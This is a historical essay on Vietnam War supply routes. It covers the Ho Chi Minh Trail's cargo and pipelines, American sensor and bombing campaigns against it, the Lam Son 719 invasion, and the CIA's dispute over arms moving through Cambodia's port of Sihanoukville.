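Most cargo moved in the dry season, from about November to April, when Group 559 filled its depots. From May to September, heavy monsoon rain turned the roads to mud, and the troops in the South lived mainly on what had arrived earlier. In 1966 American analysts judged that the Lao roads could carry 400 tons a day in the dry season but only 100 in the rainy season. The rain affected soldiers on foot less, and many who reached the South in September and October 1965 must have walked through the worst of it.

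Group 559 tried to keep supplies moving all year. It laid logs over stretches of road that flooded, and from late 1967 it used the rivers when they were high. According to Nalty, men collected sealed fuel drums and watertight bags behind a temporary dam on a small stream. At dusk they breached the dam, and the rush of water carried the cargo into a larger river, where walls of stone or bamboo kept it in the deep channel. The cargo floated about ten miles a day. Watchers every half mile broke up jams, and men downstream caught the cargo with nets or booms. The Banghiang River normally carried about 40 tons a day this way.

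Hauling fuel by road used up trucks and more fuel, so in 1968 the North Vietnamese began a pipeline near Vinh, a port in the southern part of their country. It entered Laos through the Mu Gia pass early in 1969, and by the end of 1970 the Americans had identified six lines in Laos. The Soviet Union supplied the pipe, pumps and valves. The pipe was plastic and only four inches wide, which made it easy to hide and repair. Pumps stood about half a mile apart on level ground, but as little as 165 feet apart in steep country. The same line carried petrol, diesel, kerosene and motor oil, with a plug of water between one product and the next.

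By 1973 the pipeline reached Bu Gia Map, in South Vietnam north of Saigon. The National Defence Journal puts the total length of the trail's pipelines at nearly 1,400 kilometres. The Thang Long article puts it at over 5,000, apparently because it includes lines from the Chinese border.

The Journal's total of 5.5 million tons of oil is harder to accept. The Thang Long article puts the pumping capacity at 600 to 800 cubic metres a day. At that rate, one line running every day from early 1969 to April 1975 would have moved at most about 1.5 million tons. Several parallel lines could have carried more, but to reach the Journal's total they would have had to run at full capacity for years.

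### Cargo, soldiers and deaths

The table compares official Vietnamese totals with American figures. The Vietnamese figures come from the National Defence Journal, and those for whole categories cover 1959 to 1975. The American estimate of soldiers sent between 1966 and 1971 is from the CIA, quoted by the military-history website Weapons and Warfare, which does not explain how the agency reached it.

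| | Vietnamese official figures | American figures |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 440 in 1959; 90,000 troops in 1975, plus hundreds of thousands of volunteers and labourers over the war | 6,000 porters and 80,000 labourers in 1965 |
| Soldiers sent south | About 1.1 million | 44,000 in 1959–1964; 24,000 in 1965; 630,000 in 1966–1971 |
| Cargo | 1,349,060 tons, excluding oil | 60,158 tons entering Laos in the 1970–71 dry season |
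| Deaths on the trail | More than 20,000 | None given |

The counts of soldiers are compatible. The American figures add up to about 700,000 by the end of 1971, which leaves 400,000 of the 1.1 million total for the last three and a half years of the war, when Hanoi launched its two largest offensives. Vietnamese claims that two million people used the trail include those who came back.

Estimates of the trail's staff depend on who is counted. Nalty reports that a North Vietnamese general put the number at 30,000 and that American estimates were somewhat higher. Both are far below the table's figure of 86,000 for 1965, which probably includes many local people who worked on the roads for only part of the year.

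It is unknown how many people died of disease on the trail. The official death toll does not separate deaths from disease and deaths from bombing, and it may not include soldiers who died on the walk south. Nearly 30,000 more people were wounded. Malaria was common in the mountains, and nearly 310,000 disabled or sick soldiers returned to the North along the trail, but many of them had probably fallen ill or been wounded in the South.

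Much of the cargo sent down the trail never reached the troops. In the dry season before and during the Tet Offensive, Group 559 delivered 63,024 tons to the battlefields and used another 31,054 tons itself, a third of the total. Bombing destroyed more. The US Air Force first reported that 11.7 percent of the cargo that entered Laos in the 1970–71 dry season got through, about 7,000 tons. General William Momyer, who had commanded its operations in Vietnam, later put the share at about a quarter, or 15,000 tons. Weapons and Warfare suggests that little more than 500,000 of 1.5 million tons reached South Vietnam over the whole war, but it gives no source.

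### How little the forces in the South needed

In the mid-1960s the communist forces in South Vietnam got nearly all their food locally, with some from Cambodia, and needed almost no fuel. They lacked ammunition, modern weapons and some medical and engineering supplies. *SNIE 10-1-66*, another US intelligence estimate, concluded that they had received well under 10,000 tons from the North in 1965, and possibly less than 5,000 (about 14 tons a day).

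The next table shows how American analysts expected this need to grow. The first three rows come from an annex to the CIA's *Probable Communist Reactions to a US Course of Action* (1965), the same estimate that discussed mining Haiphong. The other rows come from the July 1966 estimate that included the count of trucks in Laos.

| Date of estimate | Force and level of fighting | Outside supplies needed (tons a day) |
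|---|---|---|
| December 1965 | 110 battalions, each fighting once in 35 days | About 12 |
| December 1965 | 110 battalions, each fighting once in 7 days | Over 70 |
| December 1965 | 155 battalions, each fighting once in 3 days | At least 165 |
| July 1966 | Forces then in the South | 20–30 |
| July 1966 | Forces expected by the end of 1967 | 40–55 |
| July 1966 | The same forces, with twice as much fighting | 60–90 |

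Even 12 tons a day was about twelve times what the old relay of porters could carry, so Hanoi needed trucks as soon as its regiments began to arrive. In mid-1966 the forces needed at most 30 tons a day, while the new roads could carry 100 in the rainy season and 400 in the dry season, so the Americans would have had to stop most of the traffic before the troops ran short. The larger forces expected in 1967 might need 90 tons a day in heavy fighting, which would leave a much thinner margin.

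All these estimates were rough. The July 1966 analysts put the need for outside ammunition at 12 to 20 tons a day. US Army intelligence used the same method with different data and got 3 tons a day, according to the CIA's *VC/NVA Logistics*. Both results support the conclusion that the need was small.

The need grew partly because northern regulars used more equipment than southern guerrillas. The working papers behind the December 1965 estimate, in the CIA's *Estimate of VC and PAVN Requirements for Logistic Support Needed from Abroad*, allow each Viet Cong battalion only 19 pounds of outside supplies a day, not counting ammunition. The daily total for all 110 battalions, Viet Cong and northern together, was 4.2 tons. If the rest went to the 27 northern battalions, each needed about 250 pounds, thirteen times as much.

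Local food also became harder to get. Most regular units fought in the highlands, where little rice grew, and the fighting disrupted harvests and transport. Another American study in the CIA's files estimated that the forces needed 50 to 70 tons of supplies a day from outside, about a third of everything they used. It attributed this need to the arrival of northern units, their more complex weapons and the shortage of local food.

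By 1972 Hanoi was sending tanks and heavy guns, which needed fuel, spare parts and far more shells. In the two years before the final offensive of 1975, after the American bombing had ended, the trail carried 413,450 tons, or about 570 tons a day. This was nearly a third of its total for the whole war, and the daily rate was some forty times the lower estimate of what the forces in the South had received in 1965. Some of it went into reserves, and Group 559 may have used some itself, but Hanoi could not have moved or supplied an army with tanks and heavy guns using porters and local rice.

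## Attempts to close the trail by bombing and invasion

American aircraft began regular strikes on the Ho Chi Minh Trail in April 1965. By the end of 1967 they had flown about 185,000 sorties against it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the defenders had shot down 132 aircraft over southern Laos. Truck drivers soon stopped travelling by day, so the Americans needed a way to find trucks at night, under trees, on roads they had only partly mapped.

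### From a fence to a network of sensors

In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon, suggested a 160-mile barrier of mines, barbed wire, ditches and strongpoints across Vietnam and Laos. McNamara, the defence secretary, had lost faith in Rolling Thunder and liked the idea. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that clearing and securing the ground would take six or seven divisions and that building the barrier might take four years. Westmoreland added that no fence would work unless soldiers covered it with fire, which could tie down a battalion every mile or so.

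That summer McNamara asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the government, to study the question. For Laos they recommended mines, sensors and aircraft instead of troops, at a cost of about $800 million, not counting the aircraft. According to Nalty, they also warned that the North Vietnamese would trick the sensors, clear the mines, bring in anti-aircraft guns and find new routes, all of which the North Vietnamese did.

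Work on the manned part of the barrier, just south of the demilitarised zone, began in 1967. North Vietnamese artillery disrupted it, and the Americans ended up with only four separate bases. The sensor network in Laos, known as Igloo White, did well in a test against trucks that December. The Americans then diverted sensors to Khe Sanh, a besieged marine base near the Laotian border, so the main campaign against the trail did not begin until the autumn of 1968.

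### From the sensor to the air strike

Igloo White worked in five steps:

1. Aircraft dropped sensors beside a known road in strings of five or six, so that at least three would survive. The most common type was a 31-inch dart that stuck in the ground and detected vibrations. Others carried microphones and hung in the trees from camouflaged parachutes. The batteries ran down after a few weeks, so aircraft had to keep dropping replacements.
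2. When a truck passed, the sensors sent out radio signals. These were too weak to reach the control centre, so an aircraft circling overhead relayed them. The first relay aircraft carried crews of 17 or 18 and flew in shifts around the clock.
3. The centre was at Nakhon Phanom, in Thailand near the Laotian border. Its two IBM computers held the position of every sensor and a map of the known roads.
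4. Analysts used the order and timing of the signals to work out a convoy's direction and speed, and predicted where it would be next. If two sensors half a mile apart picked up a truck three minutes apart, for example, it was moving at ten miles an hour and would reach a point five miles farther on in half an hour.
5. A controller in another aircraft called in a strike, which could arrive within five minutes. The sensors gave only a rough position, so pilots dropped weapons that covered a wide area.

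In the 1969–70 dry season, the centre reported to airborne controllers only about 4 percent of the truck movements it processed, and they relayed about an eighth of those to pilots. By the spring of 1971, the centre was reporting directly to pilots and passing on about 30 percent of the movements.

The results of bombing based on the centre's predictions were also hard to see. Between October 1970 and April 1971, crews using this method reported destroying 338 trucks in 2,586 strikes on moving targets, or one truck for every seven or eight strikes. Major General Alton Slay, who directed operations for the Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, doubted that anyone could prove the method had destroyed a single truck.

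The North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail to set off false alarms and hung buckets of urine in the trees to confuse sensors that detected human scent. One of their generals believed his men could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run, because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle and the object fell more slowly. They could then search for the sensor and destroy it. One microphone recorded a crew chopping down a tree to reach a sensor in its branches, then screams as the tree fell on them.

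Igloo White's most serious weakness was that it could monitor only the roads the Americans already knew about. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks reached South Vietnam by the trail without setting off an alarm.

### The Commando Hunt campaigns

After Johnson stopped the bombing of North Vietnam in November 1968, the Seventh Air Force turned to Laos. It fought seven campaigns there, named Commando Hunt I through VII, and started a new one each time the monsoon changed. The odd-numbered campaigns covered the dry seasons and were the heaviest.

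Clay (1972), in *USAF Operations in Laos*, lists the main targets of the fifth campaign as trucks, truck parks and stores, roads, and air defences. Clay commanded the Seventh Air Force during that campaign, so he was partly judging his own work, but he accepts that bombing alone could not completely stop supplies from passing through Laos.

Gunships, which were transport planes with guns firing from one side, were the best weapon against trucks. The most effective, the AC-130, found trucks with infrared, low-light television and a device that could detect an engine ten miles away. At the peak of the last campaign, AC-130 crews reported hitting 8.3 trucks per sortie, compared with 0.3 for fighters. But the AC-130 was slow and needed darkness to hide from anti-aircraft guns, so the North Vietnamese ran convoys in the late afternoon, after most of the day's aircraft had left and before the gunships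 arrived. In 1971–72 North Vietnamese missiles drove the gunships away from some of the busiest roads.

The Americans also tried to block the roads. From October 1970, B-52s and smaller aircraft bombed four areas near the passes from North Vietnam, averaging 27 B-52 sorties and 125 others a day. At first, heavy rain turned the craters into a swamp. By January the bombs had loosened the soil so much that repair crews could quickly clear a new track through it. One strike caused a 200-yard landslide, up to 30 feet high, but the North Vietnamese removed it in a day. The season's traffic started three weeks later than the year before, but Clay reports disagreement about whether the bombing had achieved much.

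Farther south, aircraft used laser-guided bombs to cut a road in several places and scattered mines between the cuts. Repair crews threw rocks tied to cords into the minefield and dragged them back to set off the mines. Colonel William Skliar, who ran the Seventh Air Force's control centre during the fifth campaign, complained that the air force bombed much the same points every dry season. The North Vietnamese therefore knew where to put their repair crews and guns.

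The defenders shot down more than 150 aircraft in the four dry seasons. By Nalty's count this was less than a third of the losses in Rolling Thunder.

### Counting trucks

The Seventh Air Force reported that it had destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in the four dry seasons.

| Campaign | Dry season | Trucks reported destroyed or damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Commando Hunt I | 1968–69 | 6,000 |
| Commando Hunt III | 1969–70 | 10,000 |
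| Commando Hunt V | 1970–71 | 20,000 |
| Commando Hunt VII | 1971–72 | 10,000 |

Few officials in Washington believed these numbers. Staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote in 1971 that most officials, including Air Force officers, discounted the claims by about 30 percent. The staff pointed out that the claims for the past year exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy thought there were in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the claims by 75 percent. A 30 percent discount would leave about 32,000 trucks, and a 75 percent discount 11,500.

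Part of the problem was the definition of a destroyed truck. In 1970–71, AC-130 crews counted a truck as destroyed if a single 40 mm shell hit it, and as damaged if a shell landed just short. Near the end of the season, the Air Force tested these rules by firing at American trucks at Bien Hoa, an air base near Saigon. Near misses did little except flatten tyres, and some direct hits caused damage that a mechanic could easily repair. Under stricter rules, the AC-130s' count of destroyed trucks fell from 10,112 to about 4,600. Many of the others were now counted as damaged, so the season's combined total of destroyed and damaged trucks fell by only about 1,500.

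Photographs supported few of the claims. In 1969–70 a reconnaissance unit was asked to check 4,747 claimed trucks. It obtained good pictures for most of them but confirmed only 171. Some of the wrecks may have been under trees, and the North Vietnamese towed others away.

Sensor counts provided another check, showing about 4,500 more trucks entering Laos than leaving it for North Vietnam in 1970–71. Air Force analysts added 1,500 for trucks the sensors had missed and for any fall in the number already in Laos, and so estimated a loss of about 6,000 trucks in a season with 20,000 claims. If the same ratio held in all four seasons, the North Vietnamese lost about 14,000 trucks for good.

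The Air Force historian Eduard Mark defends the claims as a reasonable starting point because they roughly match North Vietnam's truck imports, which ran at 4,500 to 8,000 a year during the campaigns, or 18,000 to 32,000 over four years. But not all of those trucks replaced losses in Laos. Most of the Soviet trucks that Hanoi ordered in 1971 arrived well before the 1972 offensive, and Nalty thinks they were probably meant for it. The 46,000 also includes damaged trucks, some of which must have been hit again after the North Vietnamese repaired them.

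### How much cargo Hanoi could afford to lose

If bombing destroys a fraction *p* of the cargo, delivering *D* tons requires sending *D*/(1 − *p*) tons. To deliver 30 tons a day while losing half, for example, Group 559 had to send 30/0.5, or 60 tons. The table applies the formula to two American estimates of what the forces in the South needed and to the trail's average deliveries before the final offensive.

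| Tons to deliver each day | Tons to send if 20% is lost | If 50% is lost | If 80% is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (highest estimate of need, mid-1966) | 37.5 | 60 | 150 |
| 90 (heavy fighting forecast for late 1967) | 112.5 | 180 | 450 |
| 570 (actual deliveries, 1973–75) | 712.5 | 1,140 | 2,850 |

In the 1966 dry season, the roads could carry about 400 tons a day. A force that needed 30 tons a day and lost 80 percent of its cargo on the way would have to send 150 tons, less than half of that capacity. If it needed 90 tons, it would have to send 450, more than the roads could carry.

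The largest share of its traffic a route can lose and still deliver enough is 1 − *D*/*C*, where *D* is the daily tonnage needed and *C* is the route's daily capacity. On the dry-season roads of 1966, which could carry 400 tons a day, this limit was 92.5 percent for a force needing 30 tons and 77.5 percent for one needing 90. Bombing also reduces *C* by blocking roads. But even if it had halved the capacity to 200 tons and destroyed half of what travelled, 100 tons a day would still have arrived.

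Small losses can add up on a relay. If each of *n* stages loses a fraction *q* of what reaches it, the share that arrives is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Over ten stages, 60 percent arrives if each stage loses 5 percent, but only 35 percent arrives if each loses 10 percent, so delivering 30 tons then requires sending 86. A load destroyed on the last stage also wastes all the fuel and driving that brought it there. Group 559 could limit these losses by holding cargo in its depots until the road ahead was safer.

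Nobody knew the true value of *p*. Major General George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968–69, thought air power could stop no more than 10 to 15 percent of the enemy's supplies. Thomas Thayer, who analysed the war for the Pentagon, estimated that more than two-thirds of what started down the trail reached the battlefield. The Seventh Air Force first estimated that 11.7 percent got through in 1970–71, which would mean a loss of up to 88 percent. That loss figure is too high, because some of the missing cargo was in depots or had fed the trail's own staff, and the sensors near the exits missed many small roads and most river traffic.

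Even that lowest figure left about 7,000 tons, or 19 tons a day over a year. This was close to the mid-1966 estimate of what the forces needed, though they had since grown. The Joint Chiefs concluded that Hanoi could keep up a low-level war almost indefinitely but could not sustain large offensives in Cambodia and northern South Vietnam at the same time.

### What the campaigns cost and achieved

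Nalty puts the cost of setting up the system at just over $2 billion, including $1.68 billion for sensors, computers and other surveillance equipment, and $450 million for laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft. Running it cost about $200 million a year. Elsewhere he writes that operations cost at least as much as the original investment. At $200 million a year, spending that much would have taken ten years, but the sensors were in use for less than six. The lower total, a little over $3 billion, is therefore more likely, and it probably leaves out most of the cost of the bombing.

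The official history concludes that Commando Hunt did no more than inconvenience the enemy. The jungle hid the trail, and the Americans knew too little about its layout. Hanoi also controlled the pace of the war, so its forces in the South could fight less and save ammunition when deliveries fell. The campaigns destroyed mostly Soviet and Chinese trucks and cargo, which Hanoi's allies replaced. No ally could replace the soldiers walking south, but the Americans made no serious effort to bomb them until the last months.

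Momyer, the former Seventh Air Force commander, thought the bombing achieved more. He pointed out that before 1975 Hanoi never had more than 11 or 12 of its 18 to 20 divisions in the South, and argued that interdiction had limited the number it could support there. But he also thought Hanoi feared exposing more troops to American aircraft, so interdiction alone cannot explain the limit.

Colonel Herman Gilster, who had analysed the campaigns for the Air Force, argued that the amount of supplies getting through fell sharply in the last two dry seasons and that Hanoi may have attacked in March 1972 partly because its stocks were shrinking. Once Hanoi was fighting large battles every day, it could no longer save supplies by putting off fighting, and air attacks hurt it much more. Still, it had gathered enough for a major offensive, and Brigadier General Richard Cross, a senior Seventh Air Force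 officer, acknowledged that the bombing had failed to prevent this.

### Plans to block the trail with troops

Westmoreland later wrote that four divisions at most, three American and one South Vietnamese, could have ended the steady flow of men through Laos and considerably shortened the war. They could have advanced west from Khe Sanh, landed by helicopter, or attacked from South Vietnam and southwestern Laos at the same time, and then built permanent strongpoints across the roads. Another proposal was to seize the Bolovens Plateau in southern Laos and attack the trail from both sides.

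Johnson, who had promised not to widen the war, rejected an invasion. By 1968, when Westmoreland's plan was seriously considered, public support for the war was also falling. Nixon was more willing to attack, but by the end of 1970 Congress had barred American ground troops from Laos. The South Vietnamese army would have to go in without them, supported by American aircraft and helicopters.

### Lam Son 719

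The operation, called Lam Son 719, began on 30 January 1971, when American troops reopened Route 9 as far as the border. South Vietnamese troops crossed into Laos on 8 February. Their main objective was Tchepone, a road junction 42 kilometres inside Laos, according to HistoryNet. They planned to hold the area until the end of the dry season and destroy the depots around it. Texas Tech University's *Lam Son 719* describes the operation as the first major South Vietnamese one without American advisers.

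The North Vietnamese expected the invasion. In October 1970 they had set up a headquarters in Laos to defend Tchepone, and they had been moving troops, tanks and guns into the area. The South Vietnamese armoured column advanced slowly along Route 9, and on 12 February President Thieu ordered a halt about halfway to Tchepone. His soldiers settled into hilltop bases on both sides of the road, where the North Vietnamese surrounded them. One ranger battalion lost three-quarters of its men in a few days. On 25 February tanks and infantry overran another base while a thunderstorm kept American aircraft away. By early March about 17,000 South Vietnamese faced some 35,000 North Vietnamese, including the trail's staff.

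Because the South Vietnamese could not keep Route 9 open for supply trucks, they depended on American helicopters. On 3 March they began a series of landings along the ridges leading to Tchepone. Enemy fire hit almost all of the roughly 40 helicopters in the first landing and brought down at least 20. Two battalions landed near Tchepone on 6 March and began to withdraw four days later.

The South Vietnamese had brought 71 tanks and 127 armoured personnel carriers into Laos, and they retreated with 22 tanks and 54 carriers. They reported 1,358 dead, 4,943 wounded and 1,089 missing. The Americans lost 108 helicopters and had another 618 damaged, according to Military History Now's *Operation Lam Son 719* (2021). On 7 April Nixon told the American public, "Tonight, I can report that Vietnamization has succeeded." Vietnamization was his name for handing the war over to the South Vietnamese.

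The invasion never closed the trail. Trucks shifted to a road farther west, which South Vietnamese patrols barely reached. To support the troops, the Air Force also had to sharply reduce its bombing of the passes.

South Vietnamese commanders told Thieu they had destroyed more than 170,000 tons of ammunition, more than all the supplies the Americans believed had entered Laos in three dry seasons. American headquarters estimated about 20,000 tons, which would still have been a third of what entered Laos that season. The claim of more than 13,600 North Vietnamese dead is also doubtful. Even if only one man was wounded for each man killed, the North Vietnamese would have lost more than three-quarters of their force, yet they were attacking hard until the end.

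### Whether a larger force could have held the trail

Lam Son 719 was a poor test of Westmoreland's plan. Its four divisions would have been perhaps three or four times the size of the South Vietnamese force. American units could have coordinated better with their own aircraft, and they might have kept Route 9 open. Hanoi's willingness to accept heavy losses around Tchepone also suggests it considered the roads there vital.

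Nalty doubts that the plan would have worked with acceptable losses. The hills, jungle and fog that protected the trail would also have protected troops attacking the strongpoints, and American casualties would have been severe. An American division in Vietnam had about ten infantry battalions, so four divisions could have stationed one battalion for every four miles of Fisher's 160-mile line. Westmoreland had thought a fence might need one per mile. The strongpoints did not have to form a continuous line, but the North Vietnamese would have looked for the gaps.

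They could also have gone back to porters to get around the blocked roads. The early relay had moved about one ton a day for every 50 porters at each station. At that rate, carrying 30 tons a day past a belt two days' walk deep, or four stations, would have taken about 6,000 people, and carrying 90 tons would have taken about 18,000. Group 559 had enough labourers to attempt this, although patrols and artillery would have killed many of them. But porters could not have supplied a large offensive. An American force might therefore have prevented an attack like the one in 1972 for as long as it stayed in Laos, but it probably could not have cut off the supplies needed for a smaller war like that of the mid-1960s.

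## Cambodian bases, the port of Sihanoukville and the 1970 incursion

While American aircraft attacked trucks in Laos, most of the weapons for communist forces in the southern half of South Vietnam came through Sihanoukville, a port in neutral Cambodia that nobody bombed. Chinese ships unloaded them there between December 1966 and April 1969. Prince Norodom Sihanouk, Cambodia's head of state, let Hanoi use the port, and Hanoi lost it when his own government deposed him in March 1970.

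### Why Sihanouk let the Vietnamese in

Sihanouk was not a communist, but he expected the communists to win. *Good Questions, Wrong Answers* (Ahern, 2004), a CIA study of the Sihanoukville affair, describes his policy as an effort to accommodate both sides in the Cold War so that neither would absorb Cambodia. He thought China would always be the strongest power in the region. In a magazine article in August 1962, he predicted that Cambodia would one day become a "People's Republic". If that happened, he wanted it to depend on China or the Soviet Union rather than be absorbed by Vietnam.

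Sihanouk's immediate quarrels were with Thailand and South Vietnam. Both had supported Cambodian rebels, and he blamed Washington for not stopping the two countries. He broke off relations with Saigon in August 1963. That November he gave up American aid, apparently because he suspected the Americans of helping to overthrow Diem and feared the same fate. He cut relations with Washington in 1965. Tho (1979), in *The Cambodian Incursion*, also mentions disputes over islands, border markers and shipping on the Mekong. Tho was a South Vietnamese general who helped plan the 1970 operation, and he had little sympathy for Sihanouk, but he acknowledges that South Vietnamese aircraft bombed a Cambodian village by mistake in early 1964. Sihanouk then called off border talks with Saigon and said he would negotiate a border with Hanoi instead.

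Sihanouk could not easily have kept the Vietnamese out. Even in 1970 the Cambodian army had only about 32,000 men, and it had not fought a war for 17 years. Agreeing to the traffic pleased China and made him money from something he probably could not have prevented. A CIA informant said that Sihanouk accepted the idea in Beijing in November 1965, and that an agreement with Zhou Enlai in mid-1966 set the amount at 20,000 tons.

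Ahern cites an official history, published in Hanoi in 1995, that puts the cargo at 21,400 tons and the port fees and transport charges at more than $50 million. If the fees covered only this cargo, Hanoi paid over $2,300 a ton. The Cambodian army also kept up to a tenth of the deliveries, and border officials took bribes to let rice and medicine through. In *Enemy Losses in Cambodia*, Kissinger (1970) sent Nixon a CIA estimate that the communists bought 10,000 to 20,000 tons of Cambodian rice a year, in a trade the government permitted and sometimes managed.

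Sihanouk usually denied all this in public. In late 1967 he asked for an international investigation of Viet Cong trespassing, then withdrew the request. Around the same time, an informant reported that he had privately admitted allowing the arms traffic. According to Tho, he announced in March 1968 that he had approved Vietnamese requests for bases and supply routes. In early 1968 American officials thought he was genuinely angry that the Vietnamese were helping the Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's own communist rebels. He may well have been, since he had let the Vietnamese in partly to protect his government.

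### From the ship to the border

A crate of Chinese ammunition travelled roughly as follows:

1. A Chinese freighter docked at Sihanoukville, and Cambodian soldiers supervised the unloading.
2. Trucks took the crate along the road towards Phnom Penh to an army depot at Kompong Speu, where it waited for a convoy.
3. The convoy drove to one of ten to twenty delivery points near the South Vietnamese border. Many of the trucks belonged to a firm called Hak Ly. It looked like an ordinary business, but a North Vietnamese army history identifies it as a cover for Rear Services Group 17, which the communist command for the South had set up in July 1966.
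4. Viet Cong soldiers and labourers carried the crate to a base area. There were about twenty of these along the borders of Laos and Cambodia. Many had underground stores, hospitals, training camps and radio stations.
5. Porters took it into South Vietnam, or a camouflaged motor sampan carried it at night along the Vam Co River.

Ten shiploads brought about 21,000 tons of weapons and ammunition, or some 2,100 tons each. Two or three ships could therefore deliver as much as all the communist forces in the South received from the North in 1965, by the lowest American estimate. No aircraft attacked the ships or the trucks on the main road.

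The Cambodian army could still stop the traffic. In May 1969 General Lon Nol, who controlled the army, suspended deliveries from Kompong Speu, and they did not resume until early 1970.

### How much was coming through the port

The American military command in Saigon, MACV, thought that most of the arms for communist forces in the southern half of South Vietnam came through Sihanoukville, while CIA analysts thought most came down the Ho Chi Minh Trail through Laos. If MACV was right, bombing Laos could do little to keep arms from the forces around Saigon, and the case for attacking Cambodia was much stronger.

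In July 1968 the CIA judged that the arms landing at Sihanoukville were going to Cambodia's own army and roughly matched its needs. It estimated that the communists around Saigon and in the Mekong Delta needed less than 7 tons of arms and ammunition a day, so even small, occasional deliveries from Cambodia would help them. In another memorandum, the CIA listed signs of a larger traffic, including heavier communist firepower in those areas and the sinking of sampans full of arms near the border, but noted the lack of firm evidence that arms were reaching the area overland.

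James Graham, a senior CIA analyst, led a team to Saigon that autumn to settle the question. In its report of 31 December, the CIA (1968) accepted that Cambodian officers were involved. It still disagreed with MACV about how much was arriving, how much the Cambodian army needed and how well the overland route was working. One member of the team refused to endorse the conclusion that the trail was the main route, because he saw more direct evidence for the port.

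The table shows how far apart the estimates were. All except the last two are American estimates made before Cambodian records became available.

| Source and date | What it counted | Tons |
|---|---|---|
| MACV, December 1968 | Probable arms deliveries, December 1966 to August 1968 | Over 13,000 |
| CIA, July 1969 | Deliveries in the same period | 6,159 |
| CIA, December 1969 | Confirmed arms and ammunition to spring 1969 | 5,700 |
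| CIA, mid-1970 | Arms and ammunition | 7,100 |
| MACV, mid-1970 | Arms and ammunition | 17,800 |
| Cambodian records | Arms and ammunition, December 1966 to April 1969 | Just over 21,000 |
| Hanoi's official history, 1995 | Cargo through the port | 21,400 |

The CIA's earlier figure for the period up to August 1968 was higher, at 9,654 tons. The agency cut it while its informants were sending better evidence that the traffic was large. In early 1970 it accepted that between 9,300 and 13,400 tons of military supplies had arrived, but thought only about 2,000 tons had reached the communists since October 1968.

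The records came from Les Kosem, a Cambodian lieutenant colonel who had helped run the traffic. After the coup he gave the CIA some 12,000 pages of files from his home. They showed that about 18,000 tons of military supplies had gone on to communist camps near the border. That is about 20 tons a day for 29 months, three times what the CIA thought the communist forces around Saigon and in the Delta needed. Even though the camps also supplied part of the Central Highlands, the forces must have been using more than the analysts believed, building large reserves, or both.

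### Why the CIA was wrong

The argument for the trail was sensible. Hanoi controlled it, and it could carry enough for the whole of South Vietnam. The analysts doubted that Hanoi would depend on a prince who might close his port at any moment. But as Ahern points out, using the port risked little, because Hanoi could always go back to the trail, as it did in 1970.

The analysts also demanded much stronger evidence for the port than for the trail. They looked for mistakes in every agent's report from Cambodia. They had almost no reports of arms moving overland south of the point where Laos, Cambodia and South Vietnam meet, but they knew that soldiers walked that way and assumed that ammunition did too. Their low estimate of what the communists needed made large deliveries through Cambodia look implausible.

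Some of their distrust was reasonable. Agents had begun describing arms convoys from Sihanoukville about two years before there were any. One analyst remembered a case officer in Saigon who believed an agent's story that the Viet Cong were using a Soviet machine to tunnel under an air base. But distrust also led the CIA to discount a good source, a smuggler who had helped found Hak Ly and claimed to be Lon Nol's business partner. In July 1969 he said that Cambodia, normally a rice exporter, might have to import rice. The analysts found this preposterous, but three months later Cambodia was importing it. He also said that China had delivered at least 26,000 tons of munitions. Kosem's files listed 26,000 tons of supplies, including 21,000 tons of arms and ammunition.

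In late 1969 the CIA tried to avoid relying on agents by calculating how fast the port could unload ships. When a report conflicted with the calculated rate, analysts accepted the rate, which turned out to be far too low. One CIA officer complained that the analysts also took official load limits seriously in a region where people habitually ignored them.

Opinions about the war also affected the estimates. Some analysts believed the military wanted an excuse to attack Cambodia, and at least one went to Saigon intending to defend the case for the trail. The leading expert's excellent record and senior post discouraged colleagues from challenging him.

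MACV's higher figure did not come from better analysis. MACV had counted some grain shipments as arms, and its analysts once admitted to a senior CIA official, with embarrassment, how poor many of their reports were. Ahern thinks the CIA was right to be sceptical well into 1967 but should have treated the question as open once better reports arrived. Nixon demanded "a real shakeup in CIA", but its director, Richard Helms, avoided a purge.

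### Secret bombing and the coup

Nixon began bombing the Cambodian bases before anyone had settled the dispute. From March 1969 to May 1970, in a secret campaign called Menu, American bombers repeatedly hit supply dumps and staging areas near the border, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Hanoi would not admit to having troops in Cambodia, so it could not easily protest. Allied soldiers still found many well-stocked depots there in 1970, so the bombing had not destroyed the bases.

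Sihanouk was in France when anti-Vietnamese demonstrations began in the border provinces on 8 March 1970. Crowds in Phnom Penh soon attacked the North Vietnamese embassy. On 12 March Lon Nol gave Vietnamese communist troops 72 hours to leave the country, a deadline they could not have met even if they had wanted to. The National Assembly removed Sihanouk on 18 March, and the new government closed Sihanoukville to Hanoi, although informants had often named Lon Nol as one of those profiting from the arms traffic.

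Sihanouk blamed the CIA for the coup. Nixon wrote in his official account, *Cambodian Sanctuary Operations*, that the coup took Washington "completely by surprise". Ahern's study gives Nixon some support, because the CIA had to scramble afterwards to set up a station in Phnom Penh. Other Americans or South Vietnamese officials could still have encouraged the coup, but Cambodians had their own reasons to resent foreign troops on their territory.

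Lon Nol's government turned on Cambodia's Vietnamese minority of about 400,000 and confined many of them to camps. In mid-April, people living downstream in South Vietnam reported nearly a thousand bodies in the Mekong, many with their hands tied. The Cambodian government said that Vietnamese residents had died in crossfire, while foreign reporters blamed Cambodian troops.

### The incursion

Nixon approved an attack on the bases on 28 April. About 30,000 American and 50,000 South Vietnamese troops took part, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of May 3*. American soldiers could go no more than 19 miles into Cambodia and had to leave by 30 June. Besides destroying supplies, Nixon wanted to protect Lon Nol, strengthen his own position in negotiations with Hanoi and show that the South Vietnamese army was improving.

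He also hoped to capture the Central Office for South Vietnam, or COSVN, the communist command for the southern part of the country. COSVN was a small command group with radio operators and trucks, but the allies imagined a large headquarters with perhaps hundreds of staff in the Fishhook, a bend in the border northwest of Saigon. COSVN and most of the communist troops moved west before the allies arrived. The allies collected about 5.5 tons of documents, but the military's *Assessment of NVA/VC Intentions in Cambodia* acknowledged that those on Hanoi's plans for Cambodia were mostly minor papers, such as notebooks and lesson plans.

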